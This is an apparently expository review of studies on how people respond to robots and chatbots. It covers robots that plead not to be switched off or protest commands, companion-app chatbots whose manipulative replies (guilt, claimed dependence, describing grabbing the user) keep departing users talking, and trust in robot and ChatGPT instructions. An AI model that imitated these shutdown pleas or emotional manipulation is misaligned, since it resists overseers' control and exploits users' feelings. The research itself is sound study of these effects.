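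When the experimenter gave the instruction by walkie-talkie, the robot began to plead, with lines such as "You are not going to switch me off are you?" Participants had to turn a dial to switch the robot off, and its speech slowed as they turned it. The researchers measured the time from the instruction until the dial reached "off".

| Robot | Average hesitation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent and agreeable | 34.5 seconds | 8 |
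| Intelligent but not agreeable | 15.3 seconds | 8 |
| Unintelligent but agreeable | 17.7 seconds | 11 |
| Neither | 11.8 seconds | 11 |

All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. They took almost three times as long with the intelligent, agreeable robot as with the one that was neither, but the groups were tiny, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 42 seconds.

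People were quicker to switch off the version of the robot that insisted on its turn, though they should have hesitated longer if a commanding manner gave it authority. Bartneck and colleagues think people were returning the favour to a robot that had helped them, and that an intelligent robot seemed more alive. But every version pleaded, so the experiment cannot show how much of the delay the plea caused. The measured delay also included the time the robot spent talking, so anyone who politely let it finish counted as hesitant.

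In KAZU's *No Mercy For Robots*, Bartneck recalls that people argued with the robot and apologised to it, saying things like "I'm sorry! But it has to be done!" They seem to have felt they owed the robot an explanation, but not that the decision was theirs or the robot's to make. The robot was sitting beside them and the experimenter was only a voice on a walkie-talkie, yet they all obeyed the experimenter.

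### Whether the robot has to look or sound human

Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014), in *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, tested whether a robot's appearance affects how people respond to its protests. Students at Tufts University first saw a Nao put the last can on the red one of three aluminium-can towers and express pride in its work. They then ordered a robot to knock the towers down. They had to have it topple at least one, and the researchers told them that more would be better.

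When a student told a second robot to knock down the red tower, the robot objected that the Nao had just built it. At the second command, it said that the Nao had worked really hard on the tower, and at the third it said "Please, no!" and made sobbing noises. It obeyed the fourth command. The second robot was also a Nao for 13 students, and for 14 it was an iRobot Create, a machine similar to a Roomba that the researchers had adapted to about the Nao's size.

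Four of the 13 students with the Nao spared the red tower, as did three of the 14 with the Create. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from a 24-point advantage for the Create to a 42-point advantage for the Nao. These data are too sparse to establish that a robot need not look human for people to take its objections seriously, a possibility Briggs and colleagues find encouraging.

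There is better evidence that the protest itself had an effect. *When Robots Object* (Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz, 2015) reports that in an earlier experiment with the same towers, about half of the participants spared the red one when the robot protested, and none did when it didn't protest.

The paper's own experiment compared spoken protests with written ones. The robot protested aloud to half of the 42 students. For the others, its words appeared on a laptop that beeped to get their attention. Eight of the 21 students who heard the robot spared the tower, as did 11 of the 21 who read its protests. The paper concludes that speech probably made people slightly more hesitant, but fewer students spared the tower when the robot spoke, and the difference could easily be due to chance. In both versions the robot knelt with its head in its hands, so even the written protests came from something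 with a visible body and apparent feelings.

The voice may have influenced people's reasons more than their decisions. Of the six students in the speech group who explained why they had spared a tower, four mentioned the robot's emotional display, which invites sympathy. In the writing group, ten of eleven mentioned its reluctance, which suggests that it has a will.

### The same robot with and without an objection

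*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest controlled test of a robot's objection to being switched off. At the University of Duisburg-Essen, 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a Nao robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. With half of them, the robot was sociable. It joked and talked about itself, claiming, for instance, to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. With the others, it was functional and only recorded their answers.

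The experimenter then announced over a loudspeaker that saving the data could take some time and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." With about half of each group, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared that it would not get light again. With the rest, it stayed silent.

Thirteen of the 43 people who heard the objection left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who did not hear it. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, and the robot, the room and the experimenter's offer were the same for everyone. The objection therefore changed some people's decisions, even though the robot had no authority over them. But 30 of the 43 still switched it off, although they would have lost nothing by leaving it on.

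Nothing in these results suggests that being likeable protected the robot. According to The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018), more than a third of the 22 people who heard the functional robot object left it on. That is at least eight of the 13 people who left the robot on after it objected, so at most five of the 21 who heard the sociable robot object did the same. This difference could be due to chance, so the article's headline claim that people spare uptight robots more often goes too far.

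The people who did switch it off took the following times on average:

| Earlier conversation | Robot objected | Robot stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Functional | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Horstmann and colleagues started timing after the robot finished speaking, which avoids the problem with the iCat times. The delay after the functional conversation varied widely (SD = 15.4 seconds), so a few very slow people probably account for much of it.

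### Sympathy, surprise, a will of its own, or doubt about the experiment

The 14 people who left the robot on, including the one who had heard no objection, gave 22 reasons between them.

| Reason | People | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Felt sorry for the robot | 8 | Sympathy |
| Did not want to act against its will | 6 | Belief that it had a will |
| Had a free choice | 3 | Reading of the experimenter's offer |
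| Wondered whether it would continue interacting | 2 | Curiosity |
| Afraid of doing something wrong | 2 | Uncertainty |
| Surprised by the objection | 1 | Surprise |

Sympathy was the most common reason, and it was also common in the comparison of the two tower-toppling robots. In that comparison, six of the seven students who spared the red tower explained why, and five mentioned the robot's distress or their own unease. The sixth doubted that the robot would ever obey. Sympathy does not seem to depend much on liking the robot. People in Duisburg-Essen liked the sociable robot more, and this made them more stressed after the decision, but they did not take longer to switch it off.

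Horstmann and colleagues prefer the explanation that the objection made the robot seem to have a will, so people applied the rules they would apply to a person, whose wishes it would be wrong to override. Six of the answers fit this explanation, but the paper reports no test of whether the objecting robot seemed more autonomous or alive. At Tufts, students who spared the tower did not rate the robot as more like a person than those who knocked it down did, but only seven students spared it, so the study could have missed a real difference.

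Seeming alive is not enough to stop people from switching a robot off. In *It was Tragic*, Oberlender and Erel (2025) asked 40 students to switch off an industrial robot arm that had leaned and nodded towards them while they sorted screws. The arm did not object, and the students pressed the button, as did 41 of the 42 people whose Nao stayed silent. Most students interpreted the arm's movement as dying when all its motors cut out at once, but most said it had gone to sleep when it first folded up slowly.

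A plea like the Nao's expresses fear and a wish at the same time, so it is hard to separate people's sympathy for the robot from their respect for its will. One participant combined the two when he said he would have felt guilty about doing something to the robot against its will. Comparing a frightened robot with one that calmly said it would prefer to stay on, and so expressed a will without any suffering, would show how much people respond to each.

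Surprise explains why people hesitated to switch the robot off better than it explains why some left it on. People waited longest when a robot that had only been recording their answers suddenly said it was afraid, and Horstmann and colleagues suggest that they needed time to make sense of the contradiction. People keen on technology also waited longer after an objection, perhaps because they were curious what the robot would do next. But a surprised person can recover after a few seconds and press the button, and only one of the 14 people who left the robot on gave surprise as a reason.

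Participants also disagreed about what the experimenter had meant. Asked whether the offer to switch the robot off had sounded like a request or a free choice, their answers averaged 2.92 on a five-point scale, with a wide spread. The Register reports that a couple of people left the robot on to avoid messing up the experiment. But the example quoted in the paper is from a woman who was unsure how to operate the robot, so she may have been worried about breaking it.

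Demand characteristics shared by both groups cannot explain why 13 people left the robot on when it objected and only one did when it was silent. But the objection itself could have been a cue. The researchers had said they were testing a new algorithm, so a helpful participant might have thought they would want to see what the robot did next. Something similar may have happened at Tufts, where students rated how far the robot was "supposed to" knock down the red tower. Those who spared the tower gave an average of 3.9 on a nine-point scale, and those who did not gave 7.7. The students who spared it may have understood the task differently or justified their choice afterwards.

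### When the experimenter has already said to switch it off

If people leave a robot on because they are unsure what the experimenter wants, a clear instruction to switch it off should make them less likely to leave it on. Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, told 106 students to switch off a Nao robot once they had finished a task with it. As they were about to do so, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark."

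Thirty-five students, or 33 per cent, did not switch the robot off at that point. This is close to the 30 per cent in Duisburg-Essen, where people were only invited to switch the robot off. The similarity is not strong evidence against uncertainty as the main cause, because the two experiments counted different things. The 35 included students who told the experimenter that they did not know what to do. The experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, assured them that switching the robot off was safe and would not harm it. Everyone eventually switched it off.

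The paper describes the 35 as complying with the robot's request, which overstates the robot's influence. Stopping to ask the person in charge is a sensible response to conflicting instructions, and those who asked were still treating the experimenter as the authority. Some may also have taken the plea as a warning that switching the robot off could damage it. If so, they were relying on what the robot seemed to know about itself, and they no longer had that reason to wait once the experimenter reassured them.

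Őrsi and colleagues also varied the students' role. Some had directed the robot during the task, some had worked with it as equals, and some had only talked to it. In these groups, 29, 34 and 36 per cent left the robot on, which do not differ reliably. Students who had directed the robot were quicker to switch it off if they refused its request, but slower to decide if they left it on. Directing the robot may have made its plea easier to dismiss and more awkward to accept, although only ten students in that group left it on.

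In interviews afterwards, 51 of the 106 students mentioned surprise and 27 mentioned uncertainty. Students who reported more tension over the plea were more likely to have held back from switching the robot off. But one of the four questions used to measure tension asked how hard it had been to choose between the robot and the experimenter, so people who had stopped to ask would naturally have scored higher.

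A robot's apparent suffering may do very little to stop people when an experimenter keeps pressing them to continue. Horstmann and colleagues describe a version of Milgram's experiment in which Bartneck and others put a robot in the learner's place. Participants showed compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable, but all of them went up to 450 volts.

### Chatbots that plead when users say goodbye

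The closest evidence from language-model chatbots is about people leaving a conversation rather than switching a program off. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps, which offer users a chatbot as a friend or partner, respond to a goodbye. According to Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025), apps from five of the six companies studied used manipulative replies. Some chatbots pleaded that they needed the user, some asked why the user was leaving, and some described grabbing the user by the arm.

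Marketing Magazine's *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots* reports that in an experiment with 3,300 adults, people stayed an average of five times longer after such replies than after a neutral farewell. Authority of position cannot explain this, because a chatbot has no right to keep anyone in a conversation. The chatbot also had no body or face in the room with them.

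Politeness seems to have been one reason. When the chatbot presented itself as emotionally dependent on the user, 54 per cent of participants continued out of politeness, and 44 per cent did so even when it described physically restraining them. Only 22 per cent did so when it played on their fear of missing out, perhaps because people who stayed were motivated more by curiosity.

People who stayed longer had not necessarily given in. Many were trying to leave without causing offence, much as Bartneck's participants apologised before turning the dial. Others stayed just long enough to answer back, including one user who told a pleading chatbot, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". About a third of those whose chatbot wrote that it was restraining them responded negatively, and some asked whether it was threatening them.

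## Whether people answer the machine or the people behind it

The companion apps whose chatbots plead with departing users come from companies that benefit when people stay. A user who answers politely may be thinking only of the chatbot or also of the company. Only in the second case could any of the chatbot's authority come from the company.

Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, held that people respond to the machine. In *Computers Are Social Actors* (1992), he reported that even people who knew computers well applied social rules to them, such as "praise of others is more valid than praise of self". This grew into the computers-as-social-actors theory, which holds that people treat machines socially without thinking about it and without believing that the machines are human. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2022) describes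 an experiment in which a computer taught people facts in either a male or a female voice. People thought the computer knew more about technology than romance when its voice was male, and more about romance than technology when its voice was female.

But somebody wrote the computer's words, so people who treat a program politely may really be thinking of its programmer.

### One computer, two descriptions

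Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested these two models against each other. In their first study, all participants had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told some that they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with the software's programmers. If people think of the programmer anyway, the second description adds no new information and both groups should respond alike, but their responses differed significantly.

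The second study replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person in another room, and people again responded differently to the two descriptions. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer as an independent source of information.

These results suggest that computer users don't think of a programmer as clearly as they would if someone had just mentioned one. They don't rule out a vaguer awareness of the people behind the machine. Bank customers would probably react differently to a letter if they learned that a particular clerk had written it, but that wouldn't mean they had previously thought nobody wrote it.

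The studies also don't show whom people think of when nobody has told them who their partner is, because both groups had been told. People may think about a source of information differently from a source of requests. For example, a student can judge a tutoring program on its own merits, but when it asks for a password, still assume that somebody designed it to ask.

A test of whom people spontaneously treat as the source of a request would leave out the descriptions and vary one fact about the people behind the machine. For example, some participants could learn in passing that the program's maker earns money each time a user agrees to a request. Participants who respond only to the machine would have no reason to become more reluctant to agree.

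### Politeness to a desktop computer

There is also evidence against the social-actor theory for desktop computers, the kind of machine on which Nass first tested it. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated a 1994 experiment on whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer taught each participant 20 facts about American culture, gave them a test and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated its performance, either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. People tend to rate an interviewer more kindly when the interviewer asks for the rating than when a third party does, so if people treat the computer as a social actor, they should rate it higher when they answer on that same computer.

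| Study | People | Rating given on the same computer | Rating given on a different computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1994 | 20 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Replication, 2022 | 132 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

The original difference was about one and a half standard deviations. In the replication, the 95 per cent confidence interval extended to only about a third of a standard deviation in the predicted direction.

Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. In 1994, hardly anyone had used a computer that praised itself. But the original study had only ten people in each group and may have exaggerated the effect, so the difference between the two results may overstate how much people have changed.

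The equal ratings also don't show that people now see a computer as just a tool. Someone who had the programmer in mind would rate the computer the same in both rooms too, since the same people presumably programmed both machines. Heyselaar raises a related possibility, that participants assumed the two computers were connected and were polite to both. The ratings fit this idea, since both averages are close to the original study's polite group and well above its franker one. However, this comparison is risky because the original ratings came from Stanford students in the 1990s and the newer ones from young adults in the Netherlands in 2022.

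Studies of newer devices have had mixed results. Heyselaar cites work in which people returned favours to the voice assistant Alexa, but also studies in which a text chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021 produced no social effect. When people talked to a chatbot over three weeks, their ratings of intimacy and likeability fell with each conversation. These findings don't show whom people thought they were addressing, because a person who returns Alexa's favour could feel grateful to the assistant or well disposed towards Amazon.

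Recent versions of the theory claim less. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, for example, describes the theory as applying only when a machine gives enough social cues, and seems enough like a source, that users don't see it merely as a conduit for information. *One size fits all?* found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans, even after the researchers had adapted the task to robots. This is evidence that people don't treat machines exactly like people, but they could treat a robot as a social actor and still think it deserves less consideration.

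### Robots as puppets

Clark and Fischer argue that people understand a social robot as a depiction of an agent, much as they understand a puppet. A person can see the robot as machinery, as a prop that represents a character, or as the character itself, and can switch quickly between these views. Clark and Fischer therefore reject the choice between answering the machine and answering the people behind it.

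Their example is the ventriloquist Edgar Bergen, whose dummy Charlie McCarthy asked Bergen's daughter Candice to go dancing. She accepted and suggested a dance, although she knew her father was operating the dummy. In another example, a serving robot in Denmark said "Cheers!" to a woman, who lifted her glass and replied in English. She then spoke Danish to a companion, which would have been rude in front of a person who spoke only English.

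On this account, people also recognise that the robot has designers, makers and owners who are responsible for it, whom Clark and Fischer call the "authorities". A person can therefore reply to the character while holding the people behind it responsible for what it asks. This would also explain Sundar and Nass's results, since mentioning a programmer would shift attention from the character to the person behind it.

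The main objection is that people who are absorbed in an interaction seem to treat the robot as an actual agent, without thinking of it as a depiction. Malle and Zhao (2023) point out that Clark and Fischer sometimes make the philosophical claim that robots are depictions and sometimes the psychological claim that people think of them as depictions. The philosophical claim could be true even if the psychological one were false.

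*On depicting social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2023), a response to commentators, discusses how real these agents are. Clark and Fischer's original article already contains an answer to the objection. An audience at *Hamlet* can be horrified when Polonius dies, yet not call an ambulance for the actor. People can therefore react strongly to a robot while knowing that it depicts a character.

That is a good answer, but it makes the theory hard to test because it can explain opposite reactions. People who apologise to a robot are engaging with the character, while those who ignore it are seeing the machine. The theory would be more useful if it predicted when people switch between the two. A request with real consequences may trigger the switch. For example, some of the students whose Nao robot begged not to be switched off turned to the experimenter for advice.

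Asking people directly whom they are dealing with may not help much. Clark and Fischer describe a study in which 90 children and teenagers talked to a humanoid robot called Robovie. Sixty per cent said it had feelings, 89 per cent said a person could sell it, and 38 per cent would not say either way whether it was alive. Clark and Fischer think the questions were ambiguous, because "Robovie" could mean the machine or the character. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, warns that people may be unable to report accurately how they understand a robot. So a participant who says "I was just doing what the robot asked" may still have been influenced by a belief about who was behind the robot.

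### Designer, owner and experimenter

Designers and owners give people different reasons to comply, and a laboratory adds the experimenter. Suppose a household robot asks a visitor to throw away a pile of unopened letters. The visitor could have any of these beliefs:

| Belief | Reason to comply | What should weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Its makers designed it to ask this | The request is probably correct | Signs that the robot is faulty |
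| Its owner wants this | The owner has the right to decide about the letters | Learning that the owner gave no such instruction |
| The experimenter allows this | Nothing bad will happen, and the visitor won't be to blame | Meeting the same robot outside a study |

Trust in the makers is close to authority of knowledge, because it rests on their competence. An owner can delegate the right to decide only about things the owner controls. The experimenter's permission only removes reasons to refuse and doesn't create a duty to obey, although a participant who wants to be helpful may take it as a sign of what the experimenter hopes to see. Similar distinctions apply when an AI agent's permission request seems to have the approval of its vendor or the user's employer.

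### Orange juice in a plant pot

The request about the letters comes from an experiment described in *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015). People met a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or erratically and then made unusual requests. According to the University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, 40 people took part in the university's "robot house", and the requests included throwing away the letters and pouring orange juice into a plant pot.

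People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults did not substantially affect whether they complied. If they had complied because they thought the robot knew best, the faults should have made them more reluctant. The faults gave them much less reason to doubt the experimenter than the robot, so authority borrowed from the experimenter fits the result better. But if the 40 people were evenly split between conditions, the study could easily have missed a 30 percentage point difference in compliance.

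Salem and colleagues found that the type of request, such as whether its effects could be undone, significantly affected people's willingness to comply. People were still paying attention to what they were doing, so the university's release goes too far in describing the vast majority as blindly following the robot.

In *Evaluating Trust and Safety in HRI*, Salem and Dautenhahn (2015) report that participants gave different reasons for following a robot's instructions. Several did so "because it was an experiment". Some said they would have done anything it asked because the experience was so new to them, and a few said they were on "autopilot". Another participant trusted the robot's makers, believing it had been "programmed appropriately and accordingly to do the right thing".

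Salem and Dautenhahn add that some people may have seen the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer. They may also have felt safe because an established university had approved the study. The people Salem and Dautenhahn quote do not mention what the owner of the letters would have wanted, although in a real home people ought to consider that first.

### Following a robot through a smoke-filled building

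An emergency gives people a stronger reason to care whether a robot is right. Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, had a robot guide people to a room and then staged a fire. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot was brightly coloured, had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and was controlled by a hidden researcher. For some participants, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

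While the participants were reading a magazine article behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the robot lit up in red and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half it had guided badly a few minutes earlier. That half was only 13 people, so the data are still compatible with up to a quarter of people refusing. A ceiling effect may also have hidden any influence of the earlier mistakes.

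Robinette and colleagues then tested 16 more people with other kinds of failure. For several of them, the robot had stopped moving earlier and an experimenter had said that it was broken. In another version, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come. Robinette told R&D Magazine (2016) that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. The five who did not follow it must have been among these 16.

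The researchers suggest that the robot may have become an "authority figure" under the time pressure of an emergency. Its label did give it an official job, and people could reasonably assume that whoever ran the building had put it there. But every robot had the label, so the experiment doesn't show how many people would have followed an unlabelled robot, or a printed arrow pointing the same way.

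The smoke also gave people a reason of their own to follow the robot. The smoke was in the hallway they had entered through, so heading for another exit was not obviously foolish. Robinette's colleague Alan Wagner thinks people believe robots know more than they do, which would be authority based on knowledge. Weerawardhana and colleagues offer another explanation, that people in a fire may feel they have no real choice. They also note that Robinette and colleagues asked participants whether their decision meant they trusted the robot, which may have kept them from giving other reasons.

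According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette and colleagues thought that participants might have known they were in no real danger, been polite, or believed that they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. Politeness would be an effect of social presence, whereas the belief about completing the experiment would be an effect of borrowed authority. The robot had led participants to the room as part of the study, so they could naturally have assumed that it was also supposed to lead them out.

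That assumption would be even easier to make in a later version of the experiment. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), the experimenter introduces each participant to the robot, says it will guide them to the task, and leaves once it sets off. The experimenter has endorsed the robot as a guide to a room, and a participant who follows it to an unfamiliar exit is extending that endorsement to an emergency.

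People do not always follow a robot's directions. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulation in which people could follow either the robot or groups of people running towards a different exit, and most followed the crowd. They may have thought the crowd had information the robot lacked, or not wanted to be left alone with a machine.

### Naming the person responsible

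Weerawardhana and colleagues tested borrowed authority more directly by specifying who had deployed the robot. In an online pilot study, 50 people read about a robot that made the same three requests as the one in the team's video study. They said whether they would comply, and then whether they would comply if they knew a fire marshal, security guard or maintenance officer had deployed the robot.

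| Request | Would comply | Would comply if a specialist had sent the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Follow it during a fire alarm | 94% | 96% |
| Hand over identification | 26% | 38% |
| Unplug the cable | 32% | 44% |

The specialist persuaded a net six people out of 50 on each of the last two requests. Almost everyone had already agreed to the fire alarm request. The gains are modest, and the method may have inflated them, because the same people answered both questions and could easily have thought the second called for a more favourable answer. Using separate groups would have avoided this, and adding a group with an irrelevant sender, such as a caterer, would have shown whether any named human helps.

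People cared most about whether the organisation behind the robot specialised in the task. In the fire alarm, 40 of the 50 people rated this as persuasive, and 18 rated its non-profit status as persuasive. This suggests that the robot's authority came mostly from the organisation's perceived expertise. Mentioning a sender made the robot less persuasive to some people, though, seemingly because it reminded them that someone could have programmed it to say anything. One remarked that "the robot could be lying".

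A second group of 50 people ranked different assurances the robot might give. For the request for identification, only three ranked hearing that a colleague had already complied first, while 15 ranked background information about how the check worked first. People may care more about what a request is for than about whether somebody else agreed to it.

The most useful evidence on spontaneous source attribution comes from the interviews about robot videos in the team's first pilot study. Some participants made up a purpose for the robot without prompting. One assumed that it was asking for identification to check that visitors were supposed to be in the office, which attributed the request to an organisation with a legitimate reason for making it. Weerawardhana and colleagues suspect that people may invent such stories to justify a decision they have already made or want to make. If so, a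 belief about the source could be a result of compliance as well as a cause.

### What its makers intended

In *A Robot Jumping the Queue*, Babel, Welsch and colleagues (2024) varied what people knew about a robot's programming. They showed 335 people videos of a delivery robot trying to use a small lift ahead of them. They told some that the robot was "programmed to behave submissively" and would give priority to humans. They told the others that it was "programmed to behave in a dominant manner" and would not always give way, so that it could deliver food efficiently. The robot then either asked politely or demanded to go first. Anyone who let it go first had to wait 30 seconds in front of the screen.

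When people had heard that the robot was dominant and it asked politely, 83 per cent said they would let it go first. In the other groups, between 50 and 68 per cent said so. In an earlier trial in which the robot asked for nothing, between 34 and 48 per cent did.

People may have given way because the makers' intention made the robot's claim seem legitimate, but they could also infer from the description what the robot was likely to do. Those who heard that it was dominant put the chance of it going first at 75 per cent on average, compared with 30 per cent for the others. Stepping aside for a machine that will probably go ahead anyway is practical, whatever people think of its makers. It would have been better to tell participants that the makers wanted the robot to have priority but had built it to stop if anyone stood in its way.

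### Whom the robot is serving

Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Behind the Robot*, looked instead at the people a robot serves. In an online survey, 86 people read about eleven conflicts with robots and self-driving cars and said how likely they were to give way. Two of the conflicts appeared again with a person visibly involved. The average likelihood of leaving a parking space to a self-driving car rose from 29 per cent when the car was empty to 49 per cent when it was full of people. The average likelihood of giving way to a telepresence robot waiting for a lift rose by 14 percentage points when a user was connected.

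The paper treats this as a bias, because an empty car might be on its way to collect just as many people. But an empty car might also be going home, and a telepresence robot with nobody connected may not be representing anyone at that moment, so people who give these machines less priority are not necessarily overlooking a human. The version with a visible person also always came second, so participants may have thought their answer ought to change.

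Even if the effect is real, authority may not be the cause. A robot's owner can matter because they have a right to something or because they need it. Someone who makes way for a robot carrying urgent medicine is probably thinking of the patient's need, and would do the same for a stranger with no authority. One participant would have given up the parking space only if the car's passengers were elderly or disabled.

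People were most willing to accept a robot that was already standing in a queue for food, and on average put their likelihood of accepting its place at 83 per cent. One man explained that it was "picking up food for someone and got there first", citing both the person it served and an ordinary rule about queues. Others gave the person behind the robot no weight, including a man who wrote of a delivery robot at a lift, "The robot can wait. I am a human." One man who did think of the telepresence robot's user said he would feel "a little cheated" because that person was not waiting there too.

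## Instructions from AI without a body: a costly rule and an unfair pay cut

A chatbot that gives an instruction as text on a screen has no body, gaze or voice. If social presence is the main reason people comply, they should follow its instructions less than a person's. Two research teams tested this by giving people the same instruction and telling some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a human. One team found that people followed the AI as often as the human, and the other found that they followed it less.

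### Waiting for a plus sign

In December 2025, Suri and colleagues had 977 people in the United States do an online exercise called the coins task. Each person saw 20 coins, worth 10 cents each, and one disappeared every second until the person pressed a stop button. Anyone who pressed it immediately kept the full $2. But the rule was to press it only after a sign on the screen changed from minus to plus. The sign changed after 12 seconds, when eight coins were left, so obeying cost at least $1.20. Participants did not know in advance how long the wait would be.

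Breaking the rule had no penalty, and nobody else gained or lost by it. It did not save time either, because people who stopped early had to wait out the remaining seconds. But waiting for the sign cost less than it appears to, about 30 cents on average, because the researchers paid a bonus for only one of four parts of the study, picked at random.

Half of the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half read that another user of Prolific, the platform they were on, had. Of the 487 people given ChatGPT's rule, 313 (64.3 per cent) waited for the sign, as did 313 of the 490 (63.9 per cent) given the human's. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 points in the human's favour to 6 points in ChatGPT's. The researchers had expected more people to obey the human.

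Participants did notice who had supposedly chosen the rule. They rated on a five-point scale whether they had experienced it as coming from a real person rather than just a computer system. The average was 3.43 among those given the human's rule and 2.45 among those given ChatGPT's.

The experiment compares ChatGPT with an anonymous Prolific user, who is also absent from the room and has no position or special knowledge of coins. Both sources have little presence and no obvious right to give orders, so the result does not show that ChatGPT has as much authority as a person in charge.

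Many participants seem to have responded to the rule itself, regardless of who had chosen it. About a third said they would follow it no matter how few other people disapproved of breaking it. Participants were more likely to comply if they thought people should follow rules in such situations, or if they expected others to comply. Those who trusted the rule setter more were no more likely to comply, which gives little support to authority of knowledge as an explanation. Most of the compliance with ChatGPT's rule may therefore not be deference to ChatGPT.

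### Feeling close to the rule setter

Participants also rated how close they felt to ChatGPT and to other Prolific users by moving two circles together on the screen. The ratings averaged 3.9 for ChatGPT and 5.7 for other users on an 11-point scale. This measure has more to do with liking, and so with social presence, than with rank.

People who felt closer to the rule setter were slightly more likely to obey, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Among people given ChatGPT's rule, 67 per cent of the half who felt closer to it waited for the sign, compared with 62 per cent of the other half. With the human's rule, the figures were 66 and 62 per cent.

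Closeness was more clearly related to what people said they would do in other circumstances. After the task, the researchers asked people whether they would follow the rule if various shares of the other participants disapproved of breaking it, and then if various shares followed it themselves. Money could depend on these answers too. The table shows the percentage who said they would comply in three of the five disapproval cases.

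| Others who disapprove of breaking the rule | ChatGPT's rule, closer half | ChatGPT's rule, distant half | Human's rule, closer half | Human's rule, distant half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 51% | 37% | 50% | 38% |
| 41–60% | 70% | 51% | 73% | 59% |
| 81–100% | 82% | 66% | 86% | 73% |

On average, each extra point of closeness was associated with about two percentage points more of this conditional compliance. People who felt closer also expected more of the other participants to obey. For ChatGPT's rule, the half who felt closer guessed that 74 per cent of participants had obeyed, while the more distant half guessed 63 per cent.

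Suri and colleagues measured closeness but did not manipulate it, so these figures do not show that feeling close to ChatGPT makes people follow its rules. Someone who likes to get on with everybody may both move the circles together and respect rules. The researchers could check this with their existing data, because everyone rated both ChatGPT and other users. If closeness to whichever of the two had not set the rule predicted the answers equally well, the cause would probably be the participant's character.

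The equal compliance rates do not rule out an effect of closeness either. If each point of closeness raised compliance by two percentage points, the 1.8-point gap in closeness between ChatGPT and other users would lower compliance with ChatGPT by less than four percentage points. An experiment would need more than 2,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

The conditional answers contain a hint of such an effect. The human's rule did better by about three points on average, and it did better in all ten cases, five about disapproval and five about other people's compliance. The gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for closeness. But the gap was not statistically reliable, and the ten cases are not independent evidence because the same people answered them all.

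### Whether both rules were really the experimenter's

The researchers gave participants the rule in written instructions and told them it was the same for everyone in the study. The researchers had evidently adopted the rule, whoever had chosen it. Participants who wanted to be good subjects therefore had the same reason to wait in both groups, which could explain why the groups behaved alike.

The researchers had written the rule themselves. They then asked ChatGPT in 100 separate chats whether it would introduce the rule, and it answered yes in 45. In an earlier pilot, 28 per cent of 291 Prolific users had said they would introduce it. Participants didn't know that neither source had done more than approve the researchers' rule.

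An earlier series of experiments gives some idea of how much the experimenter matters. In *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society*, Suri, Gächter and colleagues (2026) gave the coins task to 8,340 Americans between May 2024 and April 2025, before and after the presidential election, and varied who had supposedly chosen the rule.

| Who chose the rule | Followed it | People |
|---|---|---|
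| Nobody named, so presumably the experimenter | 57.8% | 2,229 |
| A supporter of the participant's own party | 52.6% | 2,253 |
| A supporter of the opposing party | 52.3% | 2,192 |
| Another Prolific user, party not given | 55.0% | 1,666 |

Naming somebody else reduced compliance by an average of 4.65 percentage points, which the researchers call an "experimenter-induced demand effect". This could mean that the experimenter's authority adds only about five points to a general habit of following rules. It could also mean that naming another person does little to hide the experimenter, who still displays the rule and pays the bonus. No version of the task removed the experimenter, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

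The researchers also used the experimenter's effect to set a limit for the ChatGPT experiment. The 90 per cent confidence interval for that effect reached 6.7 points, and they decided to treat any smaller difference as negligible. The difference between ChatGPT and the human passed this test, but it would have failed if they had used the average effect of 4.65 points as the limit. ChatGPT's rule could therefore still be weaker or stronger than a person's rule by about as much as the experimenter's rule was stronger than other people's.

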